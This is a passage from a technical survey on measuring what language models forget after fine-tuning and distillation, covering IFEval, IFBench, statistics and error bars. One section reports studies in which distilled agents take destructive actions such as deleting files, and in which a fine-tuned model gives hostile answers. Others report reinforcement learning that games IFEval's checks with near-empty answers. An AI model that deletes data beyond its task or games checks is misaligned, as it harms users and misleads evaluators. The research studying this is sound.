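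IFEval also differs from most knowledge tests in that the model has to write a full answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, researchers often just compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. *InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 short factual questions and answers from two subject areas. MMLU scores, calculated from probabilities, stayed within three points of their starting values in every case. Scores on the four benchmarks that required a written answer fell by 35 points on average. These benchmarks included IFEval, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. A weakness specific to instruction following would not explain why the maths scores fell too.

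*InstructReplay* suggests that the models had learned to answer briefly. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the starting models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. Given an IFEval request for a letter with no capitals, one trained model wrote a single sentence and used capitals. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a similar change in Qwen3-4B, whose average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters after SFT. A model that now writes one paragraph will fail an instruction to write at least 300 words, even if it understands the request as well as before.

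The order can also reverse. In the French experiments of *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), further pre-training on specialist text lowered MMLU scores, while fine-tuning on instructions generated from the specialist documents raised IFEval above the starting model's score. Neither result fits the rule that models forget first what they learned last. The evidence better supports the more limited claim that IFEval is sensitive to changes in how a model writes, and that training on a narrow set of answers often causes such changes.

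### Models tuned to the test

Developers know IFEval's 25 constraint types and can train on them. By July 2025, models with only 2 billion parameters could score above 80 per cent on IFEval. That month, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on the test, and Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints.

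The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the new constraints are also harder. A model that had never trained on either set would presumably do better at avoiding commas than at counting statements and questions. Training experiments are a better test. Li and colleagues trained two models on 433 of IFEval's prompts and variations of them, then tested the models on the other 108 prompts and on IFBench. The table gives prompt-level strict scores in per cent.

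| Model | IFEval, before and after | IFBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 |

For Qwen, the training removed 68 per cent of the failures on IFEval but 7 per cent of those on IFBench. For Llama, the shares were 38 and 18 per cent, although it gained more raw points on IFBench than on IFEval. Training on IFEval's constraints therefore transfers to new ones, but how much depends on the model. The 108 held-out prompts could not be used to measure this transfer because their constraints were already familiar.

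If the starting model's score comes partly from tuning on these 25 constraints, a fall after distillation may reflect the loss of that tuning's effect rather than a general decline in instruction-following. If the distillation data contains similar constraints, IFEval is no longer unrelated to the training, so a steady or rising score is poor evidence of retention.

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to supply the reward. They trained on IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it fell from 33.5 to 21.3. It also fell by about one point on GSM8K and about two on MMLU.

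They found that models trained in this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. When someone asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, it is hard to write a good recipe that also gets a perfect score. In a more extreme case, they applied the method to a Qwen2.5 model that had only been pre-trained. It reached 87.8 per cent on IFEval but only 15.3 on GSM8K, so a high IFEval score does not guarantee ordinary competence.

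Scores near 100 per cent are a separate problem. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9 per cent for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. In June 2026 the highest-ranked open model on the tracking site LLM Stats was Qwen3.5-27B, with 95.0 per cent. A model with such a score can still drop a long way, but it may have become less reliable while still passing the test's prompts as they are worded.

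Dong and colleagues therefore wrote ten versions of each prompt, with new wording, an extra harmless constraint or a slightly different requirement. In their test, IFEval++, a model gets credit for an item only if it passes all ten versions. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3 per cent of its original value, to about 78, and that of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, fell by 61.8 per cent. Part of the fall comes from requiring ten passes, since a model with an independent 95.9 per cent chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of how much any single rewording hurts, but comparing the same model before and after training could reveal a loss of reliability that the original prompts miss.

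### Artificial requests and blind checks

One prompt in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer, which gives a name, a place and a year, takes about a dozen words. Few people would set such a limit. The program that checks it would also accept an answer that named the wrong builder.

Zhou and Shbita tested an extreme case of this by scoring a "model" that answers every prompt with "AAA". It got 17.55, against 19.72 for GPT-2, from 2019. The answer "AAA" passes some checks because, for instance, it contains no commas and stays under any word limit. The practical floor of IFEval is therefore well above zero. If the scores are of the same type, a student that falls from 54 to 40 has lost 14 of the roughly 36 points that separated it from a model that ignores the prompt.

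Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) show in *LIFT* what can happen when training exploits this gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on IFTrain, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, and its IFEval score rose from 71.2 to 76.4 per cent. Over the same training, the model's median answer to a separate set of prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some answers contained only the required words. Shorter answers had come with lower IFEval scores in the factual fine-tuning experiments, but here they came with a higher score even though the model was getting worse at the tasks themselves.

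IFEval's prompts also rarely combine a constraint with demanding work. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added other tasks to 90 of them and tested three models. With five grade-school maths problems attached, the models followed 67 to 72 per cent of the constraints, down from 86 to 89 per cent. The effect depended on the type of constraint. With a single problem attached, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with the instruction to end with an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points, while two of the three models avoided commas as reliably as before. Each type had only six prompts, so the figures for individual types are rough.

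Mittal interprets the failures as forgetting, but some may come from ambiguity. If a prompt asks for an essay that ends with a certain phrase and then adds a maths problem, a model can reasonably put the phrase at the end of the essay and solve the problem afterwards, but the checker would mark this as a failure. Still, the differences between constraint types are a good reason to break down a change in IFEval score by type.

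Whether a model reasons before it answers also affects its results. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights, and found that this changed which constraints failed. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compared answers to all 541 prompts by hand and found that reasoning helped with some constraints and led models to break others. So it is not fair to compare a starting model with reasoning on to a student with reasoning off. Even in the same mode, distillation that teaches a student to reason less could change its IFEval score. If a model reasons at length, the default limit of 1,280 tokens per answer, which *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* used, may also cut it off before it reaches its answer.

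### IFBench, LIFT and Arena-Hard

IFBench is the better choice when the starting model has trained on IFEval's constraints or already scores in the nineties on IFEval. Leading models scored below 50 per cent on IFBench in 2025, but by May 2026 the highest score was 82.9, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that created the test. In late November the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3, for Grok 4.3, so the top score had barely risen in half a year.

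Ai2 also reported that IFBench scores cluster by developer. Recent Google models scored 77 to 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9, while three Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. A generally capable model evidently isn't always good at satisfying unusual constraints, so IFBench can't replace a test of general capability either.

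IFBench may be too hard for small students. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 26.5 per cent, which leaves little room for its score to fall. IFBench also has fewer prompts than IFEval, so its item sampling error is proportionally larger. IFEval is more useful for a model that starts between 50 and 80 per cent, as many students in distillation studies do.

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released in October 2026, checks whether a model does the task as well as whether it meets the constraints. Most of its 784 items ask for a document with a given outline and attach constraints to individual sections. One section might have to be in German, mention "tournament" three times and explain how a championship began. Programs check the language and the word count, and a judge model checks the content. A student model that has learned to satisfy formatting rules without doing the task would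 fail. The drawback is that the judge can be wrong. Its agreement with human graders, measured by F1 score, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

The strongest models do well on these structured documents, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.96 and Kimi K3 0.95. Two groups of items have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole answer, as IFEval does. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 on these, the same as GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model that scored 0.59 on the structured items. Since the two models tie, these items may be measuring something other than instruction following. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether a task's constraints conflict, and conflicts are more likely when all the constraints apply to the same text. The structured items look like the safer choice for a retention test, especially if the student will write long documents.

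Arena-Hard, from 2024, does not use checkable constraints. It consists of 500 demanding requests that people had made on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's. It is suited to testing whether the student's answers are still useful to people. AlpacaEval 2, which works similarly, showed a loss in the Tülu model while IFEval showed an 11-point gain. But judge models tend to favour longer answers, so a student whose answers have become shorter may lose points on Arena-Hard even when they are correct.

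### Traits that pass from teacher to student unseen

A student can also pick up behaviour that none of these benchmarks elicits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference, such as a liking for owls, could acquire that preference, mainly when both started from the same model. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether it also happens with actions, using a tendency to delete things.

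The researchers first trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teacher, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete a file or close an account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe", or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a reversible step such as archiving it.

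Any distillation might make a student act more hastily, so a comparison with the untrained model would not show what caused a change. Dang and colleagues therefore trained two control students in the same way. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In one test the models only wrote a plan, and in the other they used tools over several turns and could look into a case before acting. The figures are percentages.

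| Model | Plan only: destructive action first | With tools: destructive action first | With tools: something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the first column, a control student whose teacher had no special tendency to delete still chose a destructive action 16.4 per cent of the time, so part of the apparent transfer comes from distillation itself. Dang and colleagues explain that these students had learned to act at once. When the models could investigate first, the controls stayed close to the starting model on first actions, while the student of the deleting teacher remained 20 points above the reversible-action control. That difference is the best evidence that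 the student acquired the teacher's tendency.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training seeds in the plan-only test gave 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent. It is also unclear what transferred the tendency. The filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the selection of remaining tasks may have passed on information. A second filter, which used a language model to look for any hint of destruction, flagged one plan in 1,200 and did not reduce the transfer.

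Ordinary held-out benchmarks showed almost no sign of a problem. The student scored 65.7 per cent on MMLU against the starting model's 68.4, matched it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and scored slightly higher on GSM8K (73.2 against 70.4). Dang and colleagues did not run IFEval, but its prompts offer no opportunity to delete anything.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task it was trained on. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security,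 although the code was the same. The change therefore depended on whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving someone, and not only on the flawed code.

An IFEval checker would accept such an answer as long as it met the word limit. To find this kind of damage, researchers need to ask open-ended questions and have a person or a judge model grade the content of the answers. They need to sample many answers to each question because most may be harmless.

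Fine-tuning often erodes safety training, so *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured forgetting on two standard safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, as well as on knowledge and maths. Tests like these can show that a student has become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but they may miss the other two problems. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, and the deleting student did damage without being given a harmful request. When the prompt explicitly prohibited destruction, such students acted destructively in at most 3 per cent of trials in nearly every condition.

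Dang and colleagues exposed the deleting student by using ambiguous tasks with working tools, a control student trained on data in the same format, and more than one training seed. They knew which tendency to look for because they had introduced it themselves. With an ordinary teacher, a reasonable starting point is to run such tasks on the teacher too, then check the student for whatever the teacher does unprompted.

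## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

A student's IFEval score means little without its score before training, and the difference is hard to interpret if anything besides the training has changed. Researchers should make some decisions about the comparison before training, because once they have seen the scores they can easily favour choices that make a method look better.

### Scoring the starting model

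The first step is to score the starting model with the same software, prompt template, decoding settings and length limit that will be used for the student. Decoding settings control how the model picks tokens from its probabilities, including how much randomness it uses. If the starting model's score is instead copied from the developer's report, which is quicker, the comparison will also include every difference between the two test set-ups.

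Differences between test set-ups can change a score by more than training does. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's distilled models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's official score was 33.8 per cent, but it scored 40.3 in their set-up. Anyone who compared the official score with a student's score from that set-up would wrongly attribute 6.5 points to training. Part of the gap probably comes from the order of the options. Their set-up always put the correct answer first, and moving it or relabelling the options usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Scores on the AIME maths questions also varied by up to 3.9 points between versions that handle diagrams differently.

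Reproducing a published score is a good check on a new set-up. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, did this before repeating another group's experiments. Their average for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six benchmarks was 64.97, close to the 65.5 the other group had reported.

A comparison with identical settings can still be unfair if the scoring script extracts one model's answers less reliably than the other's. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Some models specialised in code put the right answer inside a program, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. The script missed these answers, so the models seemed to have lost knowledge that they still had. Using another language model to read the answers improved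 the worst outlier's score but left the overall trends the same. It is therefore worth counting each model's unreadable answers before interpreting a drop in score.

A limit on answer length can also distort the comparison. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens per answer, which was always enough. Suppose a test of 100 maths problems has a tighter limit. The starting model could solve 80 of them, but 15 of those solutions run past the limit, so it scores 65. The student has learned to write shorter solutions and gets 72 right, all within the limit. Its score is 7 points higher, even though it solves 8 fewer problems than the starting model could without the limit.

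If the length limit is too low, many answers will stop at exactly the maximum length, more of them from one model than from the other. Raising the limit then changes the difference between their scores. On IFEval, cut-off answers fail instructions about how to end but can still pass others, such as avoiding commas, so an unusual number of failures on endings is another warning sign.

### Calculating gain and drop

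*Retaining by Doing* gives formulas for gain and drop. Write A(model, task) for a model's accuracy on a task, T for the target task, and T₁ to T_M for the M other tasks. Then:

gain = A(trained model, T) − A(starting model, T)

drop = (1/M) · Σ [ A(starting model, Tⱼ) − A(trained model, Tⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the M other tasks. A positive drop means the model got worse on them on average, and a negative drop means it improved.

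An average can hide changes in individual held-out scores, as in one of Joshi and colleagues' runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions with SDFT, the on-policy method in which the teacher is the same model shown the correct answer. The table gives the target score and four of their nine held-out scores, in per cent.

| Test | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (target) | 33.93 | 70.94 | |
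| IFEval | 73.26 | 57.67 | 15.59 |
| MMLU | 71.76 | 71.38 | 0.38 |
| Winogrande | 70.96 | 72.74 | −1.78 |
| Coding | 60.09 | 62.15 | −2.06 |

gain = 70.94 − 33.93 = 37.01

drop = (15.59 + 0.38 − 1.78 − 2.06) / 4 = 3.03

The average drop of 3 points is much smaller than the gain of 37, but the model lost about a fifth of its IFEval score. The rises on Winogrande and coding offset part of that loss, and averaging over four benchmarks shrinks the rest. Across all nine benchmarks the average drop was 3.2 points, although the score on WildJailbreak, one of the two safety tests, fell from 21.5 to 13.4.

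The size of the average drop depends on which benchmarks are included. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on free-form tests, depending on the task and method, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Adding more multiple-choice tests could therefore make almost any method look safe. Papers should report the change on each benchmark alongside the average.

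### Fixing the checkpoint rule

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. One training run can produce many checkpoints, and researchers usually also try several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. They should decide how to choose the checkpoint they report before looking at any test scores.

Joshi and colleagues split most of their benchmarks into a validation part for choosing a checkpoint and a test part for reporting results. For example, they split IFEval's 541 prompts into 270 for validation and 271 for testing. They then compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint: the highest target score, the highest gain minus drop, or the highest gain among checkpoints whose drop stays within a fixed limit, such as 2 points.

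Choosing settings by target score alone is usual in ordinary fine-tuning, but it can lead to larger drops on the held-out benchmarks. For SFT on the chemistry questions, it gave 2.2 points more gain and 7.1 points more drop than the gain-minus-drop rule. The contrast was greater in a tool-use experiment, where two SFT settings scored 67.35 and 66.32 per cent, a difference of one question on a 97-question test. But the higher-scoring setting averaged 9.3 points less on the held-out benchmarks and scored 40 on IFEval, against 70 for the other.

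Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gain minus drop gives a point of average retention the same weight as a point on the target task, which is arbitrary. This rule selected the chemistry checkpoint in the table despite its fall on IFEval. On bar-exam questions, it selected an SFT checkpoint with a gain of 23.3 points and a drop of 9.9, whereas the best gain with a drop of at most 2 points was 7.3. Both results come from the same method, so a paper needs to state its rule for choosing checkpoints. If one ability matters more than the others, it makes sense to set a separate limit for that benchmark rather than rely on the average.

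Running nine benchmarks on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry results to narrow the set to MMLU, the MATH problems and WildGuardTest, a safety benchmark. On the other two target tasks, these three led to the same choices as all nine. The smaller set is only for choosing a checkpoint, and the selected checkpoint still needs to be tested on all nine.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score biases the result upwards, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A checkpoint chosen this way will often score higher than those just before and after it, and its score will tend to fall on fresh questions. Another sign of this bias is a table that takes each benchmark's score from a different checkpoint, so that no single model achieved all the reported scores.

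Joshi and colleagues had only 97 tool-use questions, so they did not split them and used the same questions for selection and reporting. On their other benchmarks, they found that using all the questions for both purposes led to the same conclusions as splitting them. This is reassuring for differences as large as theirs, but offers little reassurance when two methods are a point apart.

### Testing every method on everything

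Every method in the comparison needs a score on the target task and scores on the held-out benchmarks. If only the new method is tested on the held-out benchmarks, readers can't tell whether a drop comes from the method or from the task.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows why it also helps to use more than one held-out test. It compares three ways of training a model on coding problems: SDPO, in which the model learns from a copy of itself (the self-teacher) that sees feedback on its attempts; GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning; and SFT on successful answers from the initial self-teacher. The paper uses the final checkpoint of each run, which rules out choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance. The last column averages four scores from IFEval, Arena-Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

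| Method | Coding (target) | IFEval | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 42.4 |

SFT has the best IFEval score and the worst average, so using IFEval alone would have given a different ranking of the methods. The paper concludes that SFT forgets more, but a one-point difference in the average is weak evidence for that. SDPO's 6-point lead over SFT on the target task is much clearer.

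### Comparing methods at equal gain

A method with a small drop in held-out scores may simply have learned less. One way to check is to train the methods to the same target accuracy and then compare their drops. *Retaining by Doing* did this for a version of SFT in which the student writes new training answers before each pass through the data. It added passes until the student's target accuracy matched that of ordinary SFT.

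One way to compare methods fairly is to run each at several learning rates and plot its drop on held-out benchmarks against its gain on the target task. Suppose method A gains 10 points and drops 1, while method B gains 25 and drops 5. We can't tell from these two results which method forgets less for the same gain. If B gains 10 and drops 0.5 at a lower learning rate, then B is better at that level of gain. The two curves may also cross, in which case the better method depends on how much gain is needed.

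Stopping a single run early is not a substitute for comparing learning rates. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer passes would not have prevented it. They also found that three passes at a low learning rate produced a smaller gain than two passes at higher rates.

Using one learning rate for every method can make a comparison unfair, because a rate that suits one method can be far too high for another. Joshi and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Retaining by Doing* in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trains on MMLU questions. When they used the SFT learning rate from the original training script and large batches (a batch is the set of examples behind each weight update), SFT gained 9.3 points on the target task, but the other scores dropped by 33.0. With a lower rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 points and the other scores rose slightly.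 The first result therefore reflects the settings more than SFT itself. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, also found that models with similar target accuracy can differ greatly in how much they forget.

A large drop with no extra gain, as happened here, is a sign of a badly chosen learning rate. If a method does best at the lowest or highest rate tried, a better one may lie outside the range. Each method therefore needs its own search over a wide enough range, with a similar number of attempts. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT. SDFT has one more setting, for which they tried two values, so they tested 42 combinations for it, which they acknowledge favours SDFT.

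### Counting individual questions

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and get different questions right. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 70 | 130 |

A model's accuracy can fall from 80 to 78 per cent because it gets 9 per cent of the questions wrong that it used to get right, and 7 per cent right that it used to get wrong. Harmon and colleagues call the first share forgetting and the second backward transfer. Counting the two separately raised the measured forgetting of some coding models from low to moderate.

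Some of these changes come from guessing. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. With four options, it then makes one lucky guess for every three wrong ones. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as follows and subtract it:

lucky guesses before = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)

chance forgetting = lucky guesses before × (1 − accuracy after)

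In the example, lucky guesses make up 0.20/3, or 6.7 per cent of the questions. Multiplying by the later error rate of 22 per cent gives 1.5 per cent, so forgetting falls from 9 to 7.5 per cent. The matching correction for questions newly right is also 1.5 per cent, which leaves 5.5. (For a fall from 80 to 70 per cent with raw forgetting of 10 per cent, Harmon and colleagues give a corrected figure of about 6 per cent, but their formula gives 8.)

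The correction for guessing is probably too small. It uses the error rate over all questions, but a model that had to guess at a question before probably still doesn't know the answer, and a new guess among four options is wrong three times in four. For example, an unchanged model might know 73.3 per cent of the answers and guess afresh at the other 26.7 per cent in each of two runs. Its accuracy would be 80 per cent both times. Of all the questions, 5 per cent would go from right to wrong (26.7 × 1/4 × 3/4), but the formula would remove only 1.3 percentage points.

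Harmon and colleagues also tried a stricter count, in which a question is forgotten only if the starting model gets it right in two runs and the trained model gets it wrong in two runs. The results correlated strongly with the corrected figures across benchmarks. This supports using the corrected figures to rank benchmarks by forgetting, but the correlation could be strong even if those figures were all somewhat too high.

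A simpler safeguard is to score the starting model twice with different random seeds and count how many answers change. To count as forgetting, the number of newly failed prompts after training should clearly exceed that number. This check works for IFEval too, where the guessing formula doesn't apply because the prompts have no fixed answer options. The list of newly failed prompts also shows whether the losses are concentrated in one type of instruction.

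### Adding control models

A fair comparison can show that a student changed without showing which part of the training caused the change. Controls help narrow down the cause. In context distillation, the easiest control to run is the starting model with the context in its prompt, because it requires no training. Its target score shows how much there was to learn, and its held-out score shows the effect of the context without training.

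Suppose the starting model scores 54 on IFEval, and 50 with a page of grid-game advice in its prompt. If the student also scores 50, it may have copied the effect of the advice. If instead the starting model still scores 54 with the advice and the student scores 46, the training caused the drop. This control doesn't apply directly to methods such as SDFT, where the context is the correct answer to a particular question, so there is nothing equivalent to put in front of an IFEval prompt.

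Researchers can train a second student on neutral data in the same format to separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of its form. Dang and colleagues needed this control because their deleting teacher wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, compared with an average of about 65 for the starting model, and learning to write such short plans could make any student act hastily. In the plan-only test, the student of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first 34.3 points more often than the starting model, but only 28.6 points more often than the format-matched control.

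Against the control whose teacher had trained on random tasks, the difference is 19.1 points. The more closely matched control is the better guide, but it was also imperfect. The filter had discarded many of the deleting teacher's plans, so the controls had more examples and trained for more steps over the same number of passes through the data. A control for forgetting should match the number of examples and the number of training steps as well as the format, because both numbers can affect the drop.

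Training a student on its own earlier answers tests whether a drop in benchmark scores comes from imitating another model's text. In *Retaining by Doing*, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. A drop in this control can't come from another model's vocabulary or style. But training on only the correct answers still teaches the model something about the task, so the control does not isolate the effect of training itself. Isolating that effect requires training the model on its own answers without selecting among them, as Thinking Machines did in one experiment.

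## Error bars: seeds, prompts and what the plus-or-minus covers

Even a well-controlled comparison gives a different number when repeated. Retraining the student with another seed changes its weights, and testing it on another set of prompts would change its score even if the weights stayed the same. An error bar describes how much a result varies when the seed, the prompts or both change, so readers need to know which of them the researchers varied.

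Four sources of variation matter most in a distillation experiment:

| Source | What differs between repeats | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the training data, the initial values of any new weights and, in on-policy training, the text the student writes | Train several students |
| Sampling of answers | The tokens that one model happens to pick for one prompt | Have the model answer each prompt several times |
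| Choice of prompts | Which prompts the benchmark contains | Calculate it from the results on individual prompts |
| Choice of context or data | The page of advice, or the answers the teacher wrote | Distil several contexts or datasets |

The last source of variation, the page being distilled, is easy to overlook. Researchers who distil one page of grid-game advice ten times learn a lot about that page, but they can't tell from those runs how another page would do.

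Variation between seeds can also have more than one source. In Dang and colleagues' study of deletion, each seed had its own set of the teacher's plans, and filtering left sets of 64, 245 and 127 plans. The students' results may therefore have varied partly because they trained on very different amounts of data.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran the same training three times and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial values of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts in place of the model's own. On Greek questions about maths, common sense and logic, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The mean is 73.8, and there are three common ways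 to put an error bar on it:

standard deviation = √[ Σ (score − mean)² / (n − 1) ] = 4.39

standard error = standard deviation / √n = 4.39 / √3 = 2.53

95% confidence interval = mean ± t × standard error = 73.8 ± 4.30 × 2.53 = 73.8 ± 10.9

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean, and adding runs doesn't shrink it. The standard error measures how precisely the runs estimate the mean, so it shrinks as runs are added. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. It extends t standard errors either side of the measured mean, where t is close to 1.96 for many runs but 4.30 for three, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

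The same three scores can thus appear in a paper as 73.8 ± 4.4 (standard deviation), 73.8 ± 2.5 (standard error) or 73.8 ± 10.9 (95 per cent confidence interval). The standard error gives the narrowest range, but Motulsky (2014) points out in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* that with three values, the mean plus or minus one standard error is only a 58 per cent confidence interval. The 95 per cent interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. With five runs, the t multiplier is 2.78 and the interval extends 1.2 standard deviations either side, so two more runs halve its width if the spread stays the same.

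A measure of spread can also be mislabelled. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) reports a "variance" across five seeds, but its formula takes the square root, so the figure is a standard deviation. On one task it is 18.22 points. A reader who took the label literally would take the square root again and get 4.3 points, less than a quarter of the actual standard deviation.

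The interval also assumes that scores scatter fairly evenly around the mean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that theirs don't, and that some runs go wrong. If one run in three collapses in this way, two runs of the same recipe have a 4 in 9 chance of differing by more than 7 points. One collapse in three runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. With so few runs, it is best to print every score.

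### The error from a limited number of prompts

A benchmark has a limited number of prompts, and a model may be lucky or unlucky with them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger set that the test's makers could have used. If a model passes a share p of n independent prompts, then:

standard error = √[ p × (1 − p) / n ]

For IFEval's 541 prompts this gives:

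at 67 per cent: √(0.67 × 0.33 / 541) = 0.020, or 2.0 points

at 81 per cent: √(0.81 × 0.19 / 541) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives 95 per cent intervals of about 4.0 and 3.3 points either side. The standard error grows as the test gets smaller, reaching 2.5 points for a model that scores 26.5 per cent on IFBench's 300 prompts and 9.1 points for one that solves half of the 30 problems in an AIME exam. These intervals cover other prompts of the same kind but not new types of constraint, because IFEval's 25 types were chosen deliberately.

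The formula already includes the luck of the model's answers when each prompt gets one answer. To reduce that part, researchers can collect K answers to each prompt and average them:

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the variance within a prompt 1/6. Four answers per prompt halve the total variance, and even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds of it. Each prompt's answers have to be averaged before the standard error is calculated, because treating four answers to each of 541 prompts as 2,164 independent results would make the error look too small.

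Repeated answers also need different random seeds. When Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled models, they reused one fixed seed for up to 16 answers per question. In 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark, the smallest model's score did not change after the first answer, so the extra answers added no information. With fresh seeds and 64 answers per question, two complete runs of the same test still differed by up to 1.4 points.

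Some researchers avoid this variation by always taking the model's most probable token, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, the model would then always get right a question it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always get wrong a question it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the old total, so the score is repeatable but no more precise.

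### Comparing two models on the same prompts

A before-and-after comparison can be more precise than either score alone, because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose a starting model passes 362 of IFEval's 541 prompts, or 66.9 per cent. After distillation, the student fails 42 prompts that the starting model passed and passes 22 that the starting model failed. The student therefore passes 342 prompts, or 63.2 per cent, a fall of 3.7 points.

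Someone who has only the two scores must combine their standard errors as if the models had taken different tests:

unpaired error = √(2.02² + 2.07²) = 2.9 points

Someone with the results on each prompt can use Miller's paired formula, which works on the differences. For pass-or-fail scores it depends only on the share of prompts newly failed, f, and newly passed, g:

paired error = √[ (f + g − (f − g)²) / n ] = √[ (0.118 − 0.001) / 541 ] = 0.0147, or 1.5 points

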